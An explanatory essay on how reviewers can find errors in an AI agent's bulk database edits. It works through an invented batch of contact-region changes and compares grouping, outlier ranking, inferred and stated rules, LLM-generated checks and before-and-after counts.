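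Clearer organization doesn't reliably help reviewers find more errors. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 professional developers and students to review changes to a small Java game. Half received all the changes in one request, and half received them separated into two coherent requests. The second group raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects. In an earlier study by Tao and Kim, however, students completed review tasks better when the changes were separated. Neither study tested how well reviewers find one bad edit among thousands of nearly identical ones.

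Groups can also make some changes harder to notice. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) grouped changed functions by which ones call which, and seven developers tried the result. The groups helped them find their way around unfamiliar code. But changes outside any function, such as to a global variable, didn't fit this grouping, so the software attached them to the function that used them most. The developers didn't always see them there, and one felt that some changes were missing from the display. Listing such changes under a separate heading would avoid this, as the fifth heading does for error A in the invented batch.

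Several companies now sell automatic grouping to people who review code, much of it written by agents. GitHub's *Grouping changes in a pull request with Copilot in public preview* (2025) announced a feature that groups related changes, such as configuration updates, within a proposed set of edits. Cognition's *Devin Review* arranges related edits in sections, with an explanation beside each. Kukreja's *Introducing Change Stack* (2026) describes a CodeRabbit tool that divides changes into ordered layers, with an AI-generated summary. Kukreja says its diagrams reduce the time needed to understand what a change is about from 20 minutes to 30 seconds, but gives no test of that figure or of whether reviewers find more errors.

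Some of these tools also rank the groups. JetBrains' *Group with AI* (2026) sorts changes into high, medium and low impact so reviewers can start with the most important, and counts typo fixes and other minor edits as low. That makes sense for someone short of time, but a single wrong value can easily look like a minor edit and end up at the bottom of the list, which reviewers may never reach.

HubSpot's *Agent CLI* (2026) offers a dry run that shows which customer records and values an agent is about to change. Software could group these pending edits as easily as finished ones, and the user could then correct errors A and C before they reached the database.

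Whether fixed features or a language model forms the groups affects which errors are visible. Under Miller and Marshall's rule, the "Europe → APAC" edit can't join the "Europe → EMEA" group because one of its features is different. A language model that groups edits by their apparent purpose has no such restriction and could reasonably put all 4,000 contacts under "Standardized regions", which would hide errors A and C along with B and E.

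## Flagging unusual edits: outlier highlighting in a text editor

Grouping arranges all the edits under headings. An outlier finder instead points to the few edits whose features differ most from the rest, in the hope that these are more likely to be wrong. Robert Miller and Brad Myers of Carnegie Mellon University built one into LAPIS and described it in *Outlier Finding* (2001). Miller and Marshall later used substantially the same algorithm to form their groups, but they also displayed the large groups, which the outlier finder ignores.

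Morris and Cherry had already used this idea in 1974, in a program that counted the three-letter sequences in a document and sorted its words by how probable their sequences were. This made typing errors easier to find. Microsoft Excel similarly marks formulas that are inconsistent with those in neighboring cells.

### One edit applied to every record

The outlier finder was meant to fix a weakness in another LAPIS feature, simultaneous editing, which Miller and Myers (2001) presented in *Interactive Simultaneous Editing of Multiple Text Regions*. This feature lets users change many pieces of text at once without writing a program. The user marks a set of records, such as the lines of a phone list, and edits one of them. When the user selects something in that record, the software makes an equivalent selection in the others, so typing, deleting or pasting affects every record.

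The hard part is working out what "equivalent" means. If a programmer selects "int" in the line "public int x", the selection could stand for the word "int", the second word of the line, or the type of the variable. The software rules out the word "int" if some records don't contain it, chooses simple descriptions over complicated ones, and displays its choice. It can still choose the wrong description. In one example, a user clicks just before the last four digits of a local phone number, and the software interprets this as "just before the second number". In "(724) 421-7359", that puts the cursor before 421 instead of 7359.

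Users can correct a bad guess by making the selection again in a record where the guess failed, giving a second example, or deselecting a wrong match, but they have to notice the problem first. The software then looks for a description that fits everything they have shown it. Miller and Myers considered it an advantage that users could check a tricky step by scanning all the records before typing anything.

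People overlooked mistakes that were on the screen. In one task, participants had to select authors' names, and the software selected only "Hayes" from "Hayes-Roth". No user noticed at the time. A bulk edit by an agent is similar, because software extends one instruction to thousands of records and gets nearly all of them right.

### How the finder ranks items

The outlier finder takes a set of items, such as the current selections, and ranks them from most to least unusual in five steps.

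1. It describes each item by the same kind of yes-or-no features that Miller and Marshall used for grouping. To find common beginnings, for example, the software sorts the items alphabetically and tests the longest beginning that each neighboring pair shares.
2. It gives each feature a weight. If p is the share of items that have the feature, the weight is w = 1/(p(1 − p)).
3. It drops redundant features, so that one peculiarity doesn't count several times.
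4. It works out the median item, which has the more common answer, yes or no, for every feature.
5. It measures how far each item is from the median item and sorts the items by that distance.

If x_i is an item's answer to feature i (1 for yes and 0 for no) and m_i is the median item's answer, then the squared distance is

d² = Σ w_i (x_i − m_i)²

The term in brackets is 0 where the two answers agree, and its square is 1 where they differ. So d² is the sum of the weights of the features where the item differs from the median. The scores below are values of d², since taking the square root wouldn't change their order.

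The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no feature, so a feature that hardly varies gets a large weight. It makes no difference whether one item has a feature that the others lack or lacks a feature that the others have. The formula would divide by zero for a feature that every item has, but the software leaves such features out, as it does for grouping. In a batch of 4,000 edits, the weights are:

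| Edits that differ from the rest | Weight of the feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,001 |
| 10 | 401 |
| 100 | 41 |
| 600 | 7.8 |
| 2,000 | 4 |

An edit that is unique in one respect therefore ranks as more unusual than one that is in a sizable minority in several respects. "Hayes" probably stood out because a hyphen directly follows it, which must be rare among correctly selected surnames.

LAPIS highlights the most unusual items in red. It has to leave most items unmarked, because users wouldn't know where to look if the screen were full of red.

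### What the highlighting changed

Miller and Myers compared eight people who used simultaneous editing without the highlighting and six who had it. Without it, users corrected the shortened "Hayes-Roth" on none of the seven occasions when it arose. With it, they corrected five of eight. (The eight must be occasions and not people, since only six people had the highlighting.)

That is a large difference for the kind of error a summary should reveal, one bad item among many good ones. But the study was very small, and the differences were not statistically significant. Some of the eight occasions must have involved the same person, so they are not independent tests. Even with the highlighting, users left the wrong name uncorrected three times.

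The highlighting also led some users to change selections that were already right, to "get rid of the red". They took the color to mean an error, when it meant only that an item was unusual. A reviewer of a bulk edit who did the same would undo correct edits and add errors to the database.

An explanation next to each flag might help, but the distance score is a poor explanation. Early versions of Miller and Marshall's find-and-replace program showed a confidence rating based on each group's distance from a typical match. Users either didn't understand the rating or thought it just repeated the size of the group. For a bulk edit, "the email address also changed" would be more useful than a score of 4,009, because the user would know what to check.

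### Ranking the invented batch

For the 4,000 contacts, software could use the same information as the edit list, namely the old Region, the new Region and whether any other field changed. Suppose it starts with a feature for each value:

- Old Region was Europe: true of 2,600 edits.
- Old Region was Middle East: true of 800.
- Old Region was Africa: true of 600.
- New Region is EMEA: true of 3,999.
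- New Region is APAC: true of 1.
- Email changed: true of 1.

Two of these features, APAC and Europe, are redundant. An edit's new Region is APAC exactly when it isn't EMEA, and its old Region was Europe exactly when it was neither Middle East nor Africa. Dropping both leaves four features, with weights of 6.25 for Middle East, 7.8 for Africa, and 4,001 each for EMEA and the changed email. The median item is an ordinary change from Europe to EMEA that leaves the email unchanged.

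| Edits | Differs from the median item in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Error C | Old Region Africa, email changed | 4,009 |
| Error A | New Region not EMEA | 4,001 |
| 599 edits, Africa → EMEA | Old Region Africa | 7.8 |
| 800 edits, Middle East → EMEA | Old Region Middle East | 6.25 |
| 2,599 edits, Europe → EMEA, including errors B and E | Nothing | 0 |

Errors A and C rank far above every other edit, and a user who saw only those two edits would probably find both mistakes within a minute. The five headings in the previous section also exposed them, but ranking helps more as the number of headings grows. With 300 groups, the finder would still put these two edits at the top.

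The table also shows why the cutoff matters. With a limit of two, or any threshold between 8 and 4,000, the software would highlight only the two errors. If it always highlighted the top 20, it would also highlight 18 correct edits from Africa, only because Africa is the smallest of the three regions in the batch.

Errors B and E score 0, so they rank as the most typical edits in the batch. They are inliers, wrong edits that look like the correct ones on every feature examined. Changing the cutoff would not help, because the software would highlight all the other edits before it reached them.

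The Brazilian contact (error B) stands out only if some feature connects its country with its region, such as "the country lies in the old Region". If this is false only for the Brazilian contact, the feature gets a weight of 4,001 and error B ranks at the top with A and C. A separate feature for each country would also give Brazil a weight of 4,001, but if 30 other countries had one contact each, their 30 correct edits would tie with error B.

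To flag the Atlanta contact (error E), the software would have to compare the phone code with the country, since a +1 number is unusual for someone in the Caucasus. But some people keep their phone numbers when they move. If 40 correctly edited contacts also had a foreign number, the feature's weight would fall from 4,001 to about 99, and error E would be one of 41 flagged edits. That list is still short, but a reviewer would also have to look at the address and realize that Atlanta is in the US state of Georgia.

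Error D, the contact in Kenya, has no score because the agent never edited it. But Miller and Marshall named outlier finding as one way to look for text that a search had missed, and the software could rank the 6,000 untouched contacts in the same way. If the others all have regions such as APAC or Americas, the Kenyan contact is the only one whose region is still Africa, and that feature has a weight of about 6,001. The missed edit would then be the easiest of the five errors to find, but only if someone thought to rank the unchanged records.

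### When most of the batch is wrong

The ranking works only if most edits are right, and it becomes less useful as an error becomes more frequent, because it measures distance from what is common. If a faulty script had changed 300 contacts to APAC instead of just one, the weight of the new-Region feature would drop to about 14, not far above the 7.8 for a correct edit from Africa. A rule that ignores large groups would hide all 300.

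If the script had changed all 2,600 European contacts to APAC, the median item would be a wrong edit. Every wrong edit would score 0, and the other 1,400 edits would rank above them. A user who changed the flagged edits to match the rest would make those wrong too.

So the outlier finder suits an agent that decides record by record better than one that runs a script, because the first agent's mistakes are more often isolated. Before-and-after counts would reveal a faulty script immediately, so showing the user only the outliers would be a mistake.

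The other assumption, that a wrong edit differs from the correct ones on some measured feature, is harder to satisfy. Adding features can make more errors stand out, but it can also make more correct edits stand out. A customer record with 20 fields has 190 pairs of fields to compare. If each comparison turned up one record that was odd but correct, the user would have 190 false alarms, each with a weight of 4,001. The formula can't distinguish a rare but correct edit from an error, because it uses only the feature's frequency. Someone has to choose which features to measure, and recent work gives much of that job to machine learning and language models.

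### False alarms when software checks a table

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Test*, studied error detection for ordinary spreadsheet users, who can't be expected to write rules for each table. They point out that classical outlier detection usually looks at the distribution of values within one column, without wider knowledge of what such columns contain. Other software can recognize what type of data a column holds, but using it directly to find errors can cause many false alarms. For example, classifiers for name and city columns give low scores to "Omayra", an uncommon first name, and "Antioch", a real city. In a column of age ranges such as "16-18" and "19-24", the entry "65 & Above" breaks the pattern but is correct.

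One approach is to learn rules from large collections of tables. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a separate, stricter condition for flagging a value as an error. For example, if at least 85% of the values in a column score above 0.75 on a classifier that recognizes countries, the rule treats it as a column of countries. It then flags only values that score below 0.01. An obscure country that scores 0.3 doesn't count toward the 85%, but it isn't flagged either.

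The thresholds determine how many false alarms there are. Two of the rules compare values with "seattle", using a numerical measure of how different two pieces of text are in meaning:

| Share of values that must be close to "seattle" | Distance that counts as close | Distance that triggers a flag | Confidence that a flagged value is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Below 1.2 | Above 1.35 | 0.88 |
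| 90% | Below 1.1 | Above 1.4 | 0.93 |

If those confidence figures are accurate, about 12 in 100 flags from the looser rule would be false alarms, and about 7 in 100 from the stricter one. But the stricter rule applies to fewer columns and does not flag values with distances between 1.35 and 1.4. Chen and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 labeled columns from real tables and found it consistently more accurate than the alternatives, including GPT-4, now an old model.

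A check for implausible values would still be a poor way to find the errors in the invented batch. APAC is a valid value for the Region field, and the wrong email address presumably looks like an email address. The outlier finder catches error A because it examines the edits, and only one of them changes a region to APAC. In the finished table, thousands of other contacts may well have the same region.

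### Comparing fields with each other

Errors B and E require a check across more than one column. *ZeroED* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors by how much of the table someone has to see to recognize them. A typing error is visible in a single cell. Recognizing an outlier requires comparing it with the rest of its column. Recognizing a rule violation, such as a capital city listed with the wrong country, requires comparing two columns. Asking a language model "Is there an error?" about one row at a time tends to miss errors that depend on other rows, and costs a lot on a large table.

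ZeroED uses the language model more sparingly. It prompts the model to list reasons why values in a column might be wrong and to write a small program that tests for each. The test results become yes-or-no features, like those in LAPIS, but nobody has to build a pattern library. ZeroED adds frequency statistics, numerical representations of meaning, and the features of related columns. It then clusters the values, uses the model to label a representative of each cluster as correct or wrong, and applies that label to the rest of the cluster. After cross-checking these labels against its tests and generating extra examples of errors, it trains a classifier that checks the whole table.

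One of its statistics would be particularly useful for the 4,000 contacts. For a value v in one column and a value u in another, it is

f(v | u) = (number of records with both u and v) / (number of records with u)

Suppose the database has 200 contacts in Brazil, and after the batch 199 are in a Latin American region and one is in EMEA. The share in EMEA is 0.005, so the software could flag error B as odd without any data on where Brazil is. It could flag the Kenyan contact that the agent missed in the same way, as the only one in Kenya whose Region isn't EMEA. The region doesn't help with error E, because every contact with "Georgia" in the Country field is now in EMEA. The software would have to separate the country code from the phone number and find that +1 is rare among those contacts.

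This comparison needs the whole database, including the 6,000 untouched contacts. The edited records include only one contact in Brazil, and its Region is EMEA, so 100% of the Brazilian contacts in that set are in EMEA and nothing looks wrong.

Extending a judgment to a whole cluster is riskier. If the features don't separate the Brazilian contact from the 2,597 correct changes from Europe to EMEA, the model might examine one correct edit and the software would label the whole cluster correct, including the Brazilian contact's edit. Ni and colleagues added the cross-checking to reduce such mistakes.

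On seven public datasets, ZeroED improved F1 by up to 30% over earlier methods and reduced the text the language model had to process by up to 90%. F1 combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its flags that are right, and is high only when both are high.

### Why benchmark scores don't carry over to a good batch

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many errors a table contains, and test tables usually contain many. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) compared a language-model method with eight others, including three outlier detectors, on ten datasets. The researchers introduced typos, missing values, swapped cells and random noise into 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells. Ni and colleagues describe error rates below 40% as low. In the invented batch, four of 4,000 edits are wrong, or 0.1%.

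A hypothetical detector that finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct values illustrates how much the number of errors matters.

| | Test table with 10% errors | Invented batch |
|---|---|---|
| Values or edits checked | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong ones | 400 | 4 |
| Wrong ones flagged, on average | 360 | 3.6 |
| Correct ones flagged | 36 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 8% |
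| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The detector that looks excellent on the test table looks terrible on the batch, but it might still be well worth using. The user would have about 44 edits to check instead of 4,000, and roughly one in twelve would be wrong, which is often enough for people to keep expecting errors. The 90% figure is doubtful, because a detector that does well on typing mistakes and random noise could easily miss an inlier like error E.

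The needless corrections in Miller and Myers's study matter more when there are 40 false alarms. If the user fixed all four flagged errors but also undid a quarter of the correct edits that were flagged, the batch would end up with ten new errors instead of the original four.

Passing the flags to another language model doesn't settle what to do about them either. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* compared giving models a table with its errors marked and giving them a repaired table. Marking the errors changed the models' accuracy only slightly and inconsistently, while repairing the table helped much more when the models could use code. A bulk edit is often easier to repair than an ordinary faulty table because the edit list still has the old values. Once a user decides that the new email address in error C is wrong, the software can restore the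 original.

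## Stating the rule and listing what breaks it: LSdiff and Critics

An outlier finder marks the edits that differ from the rest, while a rule describes what the rest have in common. The rule "every contact whose Region was Europe now has EMEA" covers 2,599 edits, and a program can list the contacts that break it. Software can infer such a rule from the edits, or a person can state it, ideally before looking at them, so that wrong edits don't shape the rule.

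### How LSdiff infers rules

LSdiff, short for Logical Structural Diff, infers rules from two versions of a program. *Discovering and Representing Systematic Code Changes* (Kim and Notkin, 2009) describes it as a tool for reviewers who want to know what a colleague changed and whether the colleague finished the change. The standard tool, diff, lists added and deleted lines one file at a time. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer moved shared code into a common class and changed 723 lines in nine files. A reviewer who reads those lines can't easily tell whether all of them served that purpose, and the list doesn't include places the programmer forgot to change.

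LSdiff works in four steps.

1. It turns each version into a list of facts, such as "the class Bus has a method called start" or "start calls the method log". (A class is a collection of methods and data.)
2. It compares the two lists. A fact that is only in the new version counts as added, and one that is only in the old version counts as deleted. LSdiff ignores differences that come only from renaming.
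3. It searches for rules of the form "if this held before, that changed". It tries short conditions first, lengthens the most promising ones, and keeps the rules that fit well enough.
4. It picks a small set of rules that explains the same changes as the full set, and lists every change that no rule explains.

The user guide, *Logical Structural Diff*, has an example from dnsjava, a Java library for looking up internet domain names. Slightly shortened, the rule is

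before_accesses(TXTRecord#strings, x) ⇒ deleted_method(x)

In words, every method that used the data field "strings" in the old version is gone from the new one. Six deleted methods support the rule. A seventh method used the field but is still there, so LSdiff reports it as an exception. A rule's accuracy is

accuracy = matches / (matches + exceptions)

which is 6/7 here, or about 0.86. In their evaluation, Kim and Notkin accepted a rule if its accuracy was at least 0.75, it had at least three matches, and its condition had no more than two parts.

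In *LSdiff*, Loh and Kim (2010) describe a fictional reviewer who faces 49 blocks of changes in 17 files, taken from two real releases of dnsjava. LSdiff reduces them to six rules. One rule has an accuracy below 100%, and its exception leads her to a method that her colleague should have updated but forgot. With diff, she would have had to work out the pattern herself and then search the old code for places that fit it. Loh and Kim also added a translator that turns the rules into English sentences, which most people in a preliminary test preferred to the logical notation.

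### What the rules compress and what they omit

Kim and Notkin ran LSdiff on ten revisions of one program, 29 releases of another and ten versions of LSdiff itself. On average, rules explained 75% of the changed facts, and the output was 9.3 times shorter than the list of those facts. Diff produced an average of 997 changed lines in 16 files, while LSdiff produced seven rules and 27 unexplained changes. For some pairs of versions, LSdiff found no rules and did not shorten the list, and for one pair its output was 36 times shorter.

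Some of the shortening relative to diff comes from leaving things out. LSdiff's facts cover which classes, methods and fields exist and how they use each other. If a programmer changed a time limit from 30 seconds to 300, no fact would change, and LSdiff wouldn't show the edit even as an unexplained one. A database edit list avoids this problem because it records values. (For changed numbers, another tool, ChARLES, fits formulas.)

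Kim and Notkin also showed a web page based on LSdiff's output to five software engineers at a large e-commerce company, with six to more than 30 years of experience. One said, "This 'except' thing is great!" Others were less sure that it would help with many unrelated changes, or with changes to a single file. One expected the tool to look for relationships that don't exist. The researchers had made the page by hand, and the hour-long discussion didn't test whether an exception would help anyone find a mistake.

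### Exceptions and leftover edits

LSdiff reports two easily confused kinds of irregularity. An exception is a record that meets a rule's condition but did not get the change the rule describes. It may not have changed at all, in which case it isn't in the edit list. A leftover edit is a change that no rule explains, so it is always in the edit list.

Suppose software applied LSdiff's method and thresholds to all 10,000 contacts in the invented batch. Suppose also that the Kenyan contact is the only unedited one with Europe, Middle East or Africa as its Region. The software would probably find three rules:

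| Inferred rule | Matches | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| If Region was Europe, it is now EMEA | 2,599, including errors B and E | Error A |
| If Region was Middle East, it is now EMEA | 800 | None |
| If Region was Africa, it is now EMEA | 600, including error C | Error D |

Contact A's change from Europe to APAC and contact C's new email address would be leftover edits, because each kind of change occurs only once and a rule needs at least three matches.

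Error A is therefore both an exception and a leftover edit. The contact's Region was Europe but didn't change to EMEA, and the change it got instead fits no rule. Error C, the altered email address, is only a leftover edit, because the contact's Region changed as it should. A summary that listed only exceptions would omit it. Error D, the Kenyan contact, is only an exception, so a summary that listed only leftover edits would omit it.

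Three rules and two leftover edits would replace 4,001 lines and point to three of the five errors. Grouping and outlier flags found error D only if someone also ran them on the unedited contacts. LSdiff's method always checks unedited records because it needs them to calculate a rule's accuracy.

Errors B and E count as matches, so they slightly strengthen the rule that hides them. The first rule does contain a clue to error B, though. The user asked for changes by country, but the rule's condition is the old Region, so a careful reader might wonder whether some contacts with the Region Europe were in other parts of the world.

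### When a repeated mistake becomes a rule

An inferred rule describes what the agent did, whether or not the user wanted it. If a faulty script had changed all 800 Middle Eastern contacts to APAC, the software would infer "if Region was Middle East, it is now APAC", with 800 matches and no exceptions. It would present this rule exactly as it presents the correct ones. A user who read the three rules would probably see the mistake at once, but a user who went straight to the exceptions would miss it.

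Missed edits can also go unreported if there are too many of them. Before the batch, 601 contacts had the Region Africa. If the agent had missed 150 of them, the rule for Africa would still have an accuracy just over the threshold of 0.75, and the software would list all 150 as exceptions. If it had missed 151, the accuracy would fall just below the threshold. The software would then drop the rule and its list of exceptions, unless a narrower rule covered some of the same contacts.

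A stated rule has no such threshold, and an agent can't make a mistake part of the rule by repeating it. *Software Evolution* (Kim, Meng and Zhang, 2019) describes tools that find bugs by checking code against rules, which may be stated by a person or inferred from patterns in existing code. One of these tools, by Engler and colleagues, lets programmers write rules such as "release locks after acquiring them" and reports any code that breaks them.

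### Critics: generalizing from one edit

Writing a rule from scratch can be hard, even for someone who would recognize a correct edit immediately. In *Interactive Code Review for Systematic Changes*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2015) presented Critics, a tool that lets a reviewer start with one edit and decide how far to generalize it. They built it partly because LSdiff takes no guidance from the reviewer and so generates many rules, most of which it discards.

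Zhang, Song and Kim's *Critics* gives the example of a programmer, Alice, who replaces statements that print to the screen with calls to a logging library. The reviewer, Barry, selects one of these edits. Critics adds the unchanged code that the edit depends on, here an "if" condition, and makes a template with a "before" half and an "after" half. It then searches the old version of the program for the "before" half and the new version for the "after" half.

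- Code that matches both halves is a similar edit.
- Code that matches only one half is a possible mistake. If it matches only the "before" half, Alice either missed it or changed it differently.

Barry's first search finds a method that Alice forgot. He then loosens the template by letting the names "log" and "debug" stand for any name, and the search also finds an edit that uses "myLogger" and "error". When he drops the "if" condition, it finds another edit inside a loop.

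Loosening the template also lets more errors match. If "debug" can stand for any method, an edit that calls the wrong method will match too. Likewise, if a reviewer of the contacts let EMEA stand for any new Region, they would accept the change to APAC.

Zhang's *Leveraging Program Commonalities and Variations for Systematic Software Development and Maintenance* (2019) gives another example that closely resembles error A. It is adapted from a change made in 42 places in a Java toolkit. In one place, the programmer has swapped the commands for expanding and collapsing an item. Critics lists that place as inconsistent because the code matches the "before" half but not the "after" half.

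### How well reviewers did with Critics

Zhang reports a study in which 12 students each reviewed two sets of changes, one with Critics and the other with the ordinary diff and text search in Eclipse, a programming environment. The sets had 190 and 680 changed lines. The researchers randomized the order of the tools and tasks. Students started from one edit and had to find similar edits, inconsistent edits, and places where the programmer had missed the edit.

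| | With Critics | With ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on similar edits | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Correct answers on inconsistent edits | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Correct answers on missed edits | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Mean time, 190 changed lines | 18:32 | 20:24 |
| Mean time, 680 changed lines | 20:20 | 30:53 |

Zhang sums this up as 47% more mistakes found in 32% less time, but neither figure follows from the table. The counts for inconsistent and missed edits give 64% more mistakes found. In the dissertation's text, only four people found the missed edits with ordinary tools, which also contradicts the table. The overall mean times were 19:26 and 25:39, a saving of 24% that was not statistically significant. The advantages in finding inconsistent and missed edits were significant.

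For missed edits, Critics helped more with the larger set of changes, where five of six people answered correctly with it and two of six without it. On the smaller set, six answered correctly with it and five without it. This is encouraging for bulk edits, but the researchers told participants to look for inconsistent and missed edits and gave them an edit to start from, while someone who trusts an agent's report might never start looking.

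Choosing the right template was also difficult. Four participants took longer with Critics because they weren't sure which parts to generalize. In a separate test on six sets of similar edits, a script imitated how participants had generalized their templates. It found every similar edit in four sets and 90% of them in a fifth, but only a third in the sixth. LASE, a tool that derives its template automatically from two examples, also found only a third of the edits in one set, though it was a different set.

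Six Salesforce employees from one team tried Critics on their colleagues' changes and wanted it in their own review software. One said that reviewers there rarely looked for missed updates unless they knew the code very well. Another said the team relied on automated tests to find missed updates, but that this didn't work very well.

### The instruction as four checks

The invented batch doesn't require a template, because the user's instruction is already precise enough to write as a test. If L is the list of countries, the instruction becomes four checks:

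1. Every edited contact has a Country in L.
2. Every edited contact has EMEA as its new Region.
3. No edited contact has a change in any other field.
4. The agent edited every contact with a Country in L, unless its Region was already EMEA.

| Check | Contacts it applies to | Contacts that pass | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right records | 4,000 | 3,999 | Error B, the Brazilian contact |
| 2. Right new value | 4,000 | 3,999 | Error A, changed to APAC |
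| 3. Nothing else changed | 4,000 | 3,999 | Error C, with the altered email address |
| 4. Nothing missed | 4,000 | 3,999 | Error D, the Kenyan contact |

The user has four contacts to look at, and all four are errors. No earlier summary of the batch did as well. Batch size wouldn't change this result, because a check lists one wrong edit among four million as readily as one among 4,000. But the first and fourth checks need the whole database, not just the edit list.

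Error E passes all four, because the Atlanta contact's Country is "Georgia" and Georgia is in L. To catch it, someone would have to think of comparing the phone code with the country, as with grouping and outlier flags.

A stated rule can also be wrong. If the user forgot to put Kenya in L, the fourth check would not list the missed contact, and the first would wrongly list every Kenyan contact that the agent had edited correctly. The user would at least notice the false alarms.

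The problem is worse if the agent writes the checks and repeats its own misunderstanding. Error B probably happened because the agent selected contacts by their old Region. If it wrote the first check as "every edited contact had Europe, Middle East or Africa as its Region", the Brazilian contact would pass.

### Instructions that a test can't capture

Many instructions have nothing like L. "Archive what looks unimportant" is clear about the action but not about which messages it applies to. The second and third checks still work, since a program can confirm that every edited message is now in the archive and that nothing else about it changed. The first and fourth need a test for "unimportant". So a program could catch a message the agent had put in the trash by mistake, but not a job offer it had archived.

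The user could define a substitute, such as "the message came from a mailing list, and I have never replied to the sender". The agent would probably have changed some messages that don't fit this rule and left alone some that do. Many of these exceptions would be sensible decisions. People give such a job to a language model because they expect it to judge better than a simple rule.

A partial rule may be more useful. "Archive nothing from my bank, my employer or my family" doesn't define importance, but every message that breaks it deserves a look. Users could find such rules the way Barry refined his template, by taking one message they would hate to lose and deciding which of its features matter. Messages that no partial rule covers would still go unchecked.

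Even rules that programmers have already automated can be hard to recover from their descriptions. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 checks from Android Lint, a program that looks for mistakes in Android app code. They found that 22 of the official descriptions left out something the check's tests required. One referred to external documentation without stating the naming rules that its tests required. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which used language models to turn policy documents into rules, likewise warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

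### Checks written by language models

Most users can't program the four checks, but a language model can write them. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 turned 607 written policies into formal rules in 34 minutes, at about three cents per policy. The compiler, which translates the rules into executable form, accepted 605 on the first attempt and the other two on the second.

A compiler can check whether a rule is well formed but not whether it matches the policy's meaning, so the study needed a separate review for meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that language models usually produce valid formal statements, at rates above 90%, but capture the intended meaning much less reliably.

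Fakorede and colleagues measured how often generated checks work. They gave four models the descriptions of 113 Android Lint rules and ran the resulting checks on the original tests, which the models couldn't see. On the first attempt, 13% to 34% passed. When the models also received relevant documentation and could correct each check up to four times using error messages, 57% to 85% passed. These weren't the strongest models available even in mid-2026, and many first attempts failed because the models called functions that Android Lint doesn't have. A check on one field of a customer table is also much simpler than an Android Lint check.

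The way the checks failed is more worrying. Of the 441 that ran but didn't pass the tests, 87% missed problems they should have reported, and nearly half of the 441 reported nothing. When a check reports nothing, a user can't tell whether it is broken or the batch has no problems.

A simple precaution is to run each check on a copy of the data that contains a known error, such as a Brazilian contact with the Region EMEA. If the check reports nothing, it doesn't work. Fakorede and colleagues used the same idea on their benchmark, replacing each original check with an empty one and dropping the four checks whose tests still passed.

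Simple rules are easier to draft. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one policy sentence in five separate runs. All five final rules passed all six hidden test cases, although two first needed the same syntax error corrected. One sentence is very little evidence, but it resembles the Region instruction more closely than an Android check does.

Rules that compare fields seem to be harder. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) had three small models write rules from examples of faulty records, including contact records based on real Austrian addresses. With no instruction to translate, the models had to work out what was wrong with each record, sometimes with hints. The rules had a mean F1 of 0.66 on the records they were written from, but only 0.4 for contradictions between fields, such as a postal code that doesn't belong to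 the city. A check for error E would have to find this kind of contradiction, between a phone code and a country.

*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) points out that nothing in an agent's proposed specification indicates when it is wrong. One remedy is to translate the specification back into English. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system in which the back-translator sees the formal rule but not the original requirement, so it can't repeat the user's wording. The system then compares the translation with the requirement and also looks for requirements that have no rule. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model compares each rule with its source sentence in a separate request, and a person reviews the doubtful rules.

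Back-translation could expose the agent's misreading in error B. A user who asked for changes by country would read "every edited contact had Europe, Middle East or Africa as its Region" and could object without looking at any code. Back-translation wouldn't help with error E, because "the contact's Country is Georgia" is an accurate translation of what the user asked for.

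## Comparing values before and after: transition tables and Data Diff

The four checks on the Region instruction worked because the user could write the instruction as a test. Before-and-after counts don't need one. Software counts the values in a field before and after the job, and the user looks for numbers that seem wrong.

A summary of a bulk edit can present counts as totals or as a transition table, and the two are easy to confuse. Totals give the number of records that hold each value before and after the job. A transition table gives the number of records for each pair of old and new values, so the user can also see which new values the records with each old value now have.

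### Totals for the invented batch

Across all 10,000 contacts, the totals for the Region field are:

| Region | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2,600 | 0 | −2,600 |
| Middle East | 800 | 0 | −800 |
| Africa | 601 | 1 | −600 |
| EMEA | 0 | 3,999 | +3,999 |
| Americas | 3,999 | 3,999 | 0 |
| APAC | 2,000 | 2,001 | +1 |

Error D, the missed Kenyan contact, is easy to find here. Europe and Middle East have dropped to zero but Africa still has one contact, and a user would naturally ask why.

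Error A is the extra contact in APAC. The instruction wouldn't move any contacts there, so even a rise of one means something went wrong. Without the last column, the user would have to notice that 2,000 had become 2,001. If colleagues were adding customers while the agent worked, the user might well assume they had added the extra contact.

Errors B and E are among the 3,999 contacts the agent assigned to EMEA. That total happens to be correct because the agent wrongly included two contacts, the Brazilian and Atlanta ones, and wrongly left out two others, A and D.

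Error C doesn't affect the Region totals, and totals for the Email field would be useless because almost every address occurs once. A cruder count of how many contacts changed in each field works better. It gives 4,000 for Region, one for Email and none for any other field.

### The same contacts in a transition table

Here each row is an old Region and each column a new one.

| Old Region | EMEA | Africa | Americas | APAC | Total before |
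|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2,599 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2,600 |
| Middle East | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Africa | 600 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 601 |
| Americas | 0 | 0 | 3,999 | 0 | 3,999 |
| APAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total after | 3,999 | 1 | 3,999 | 2,001 | 10,000 |

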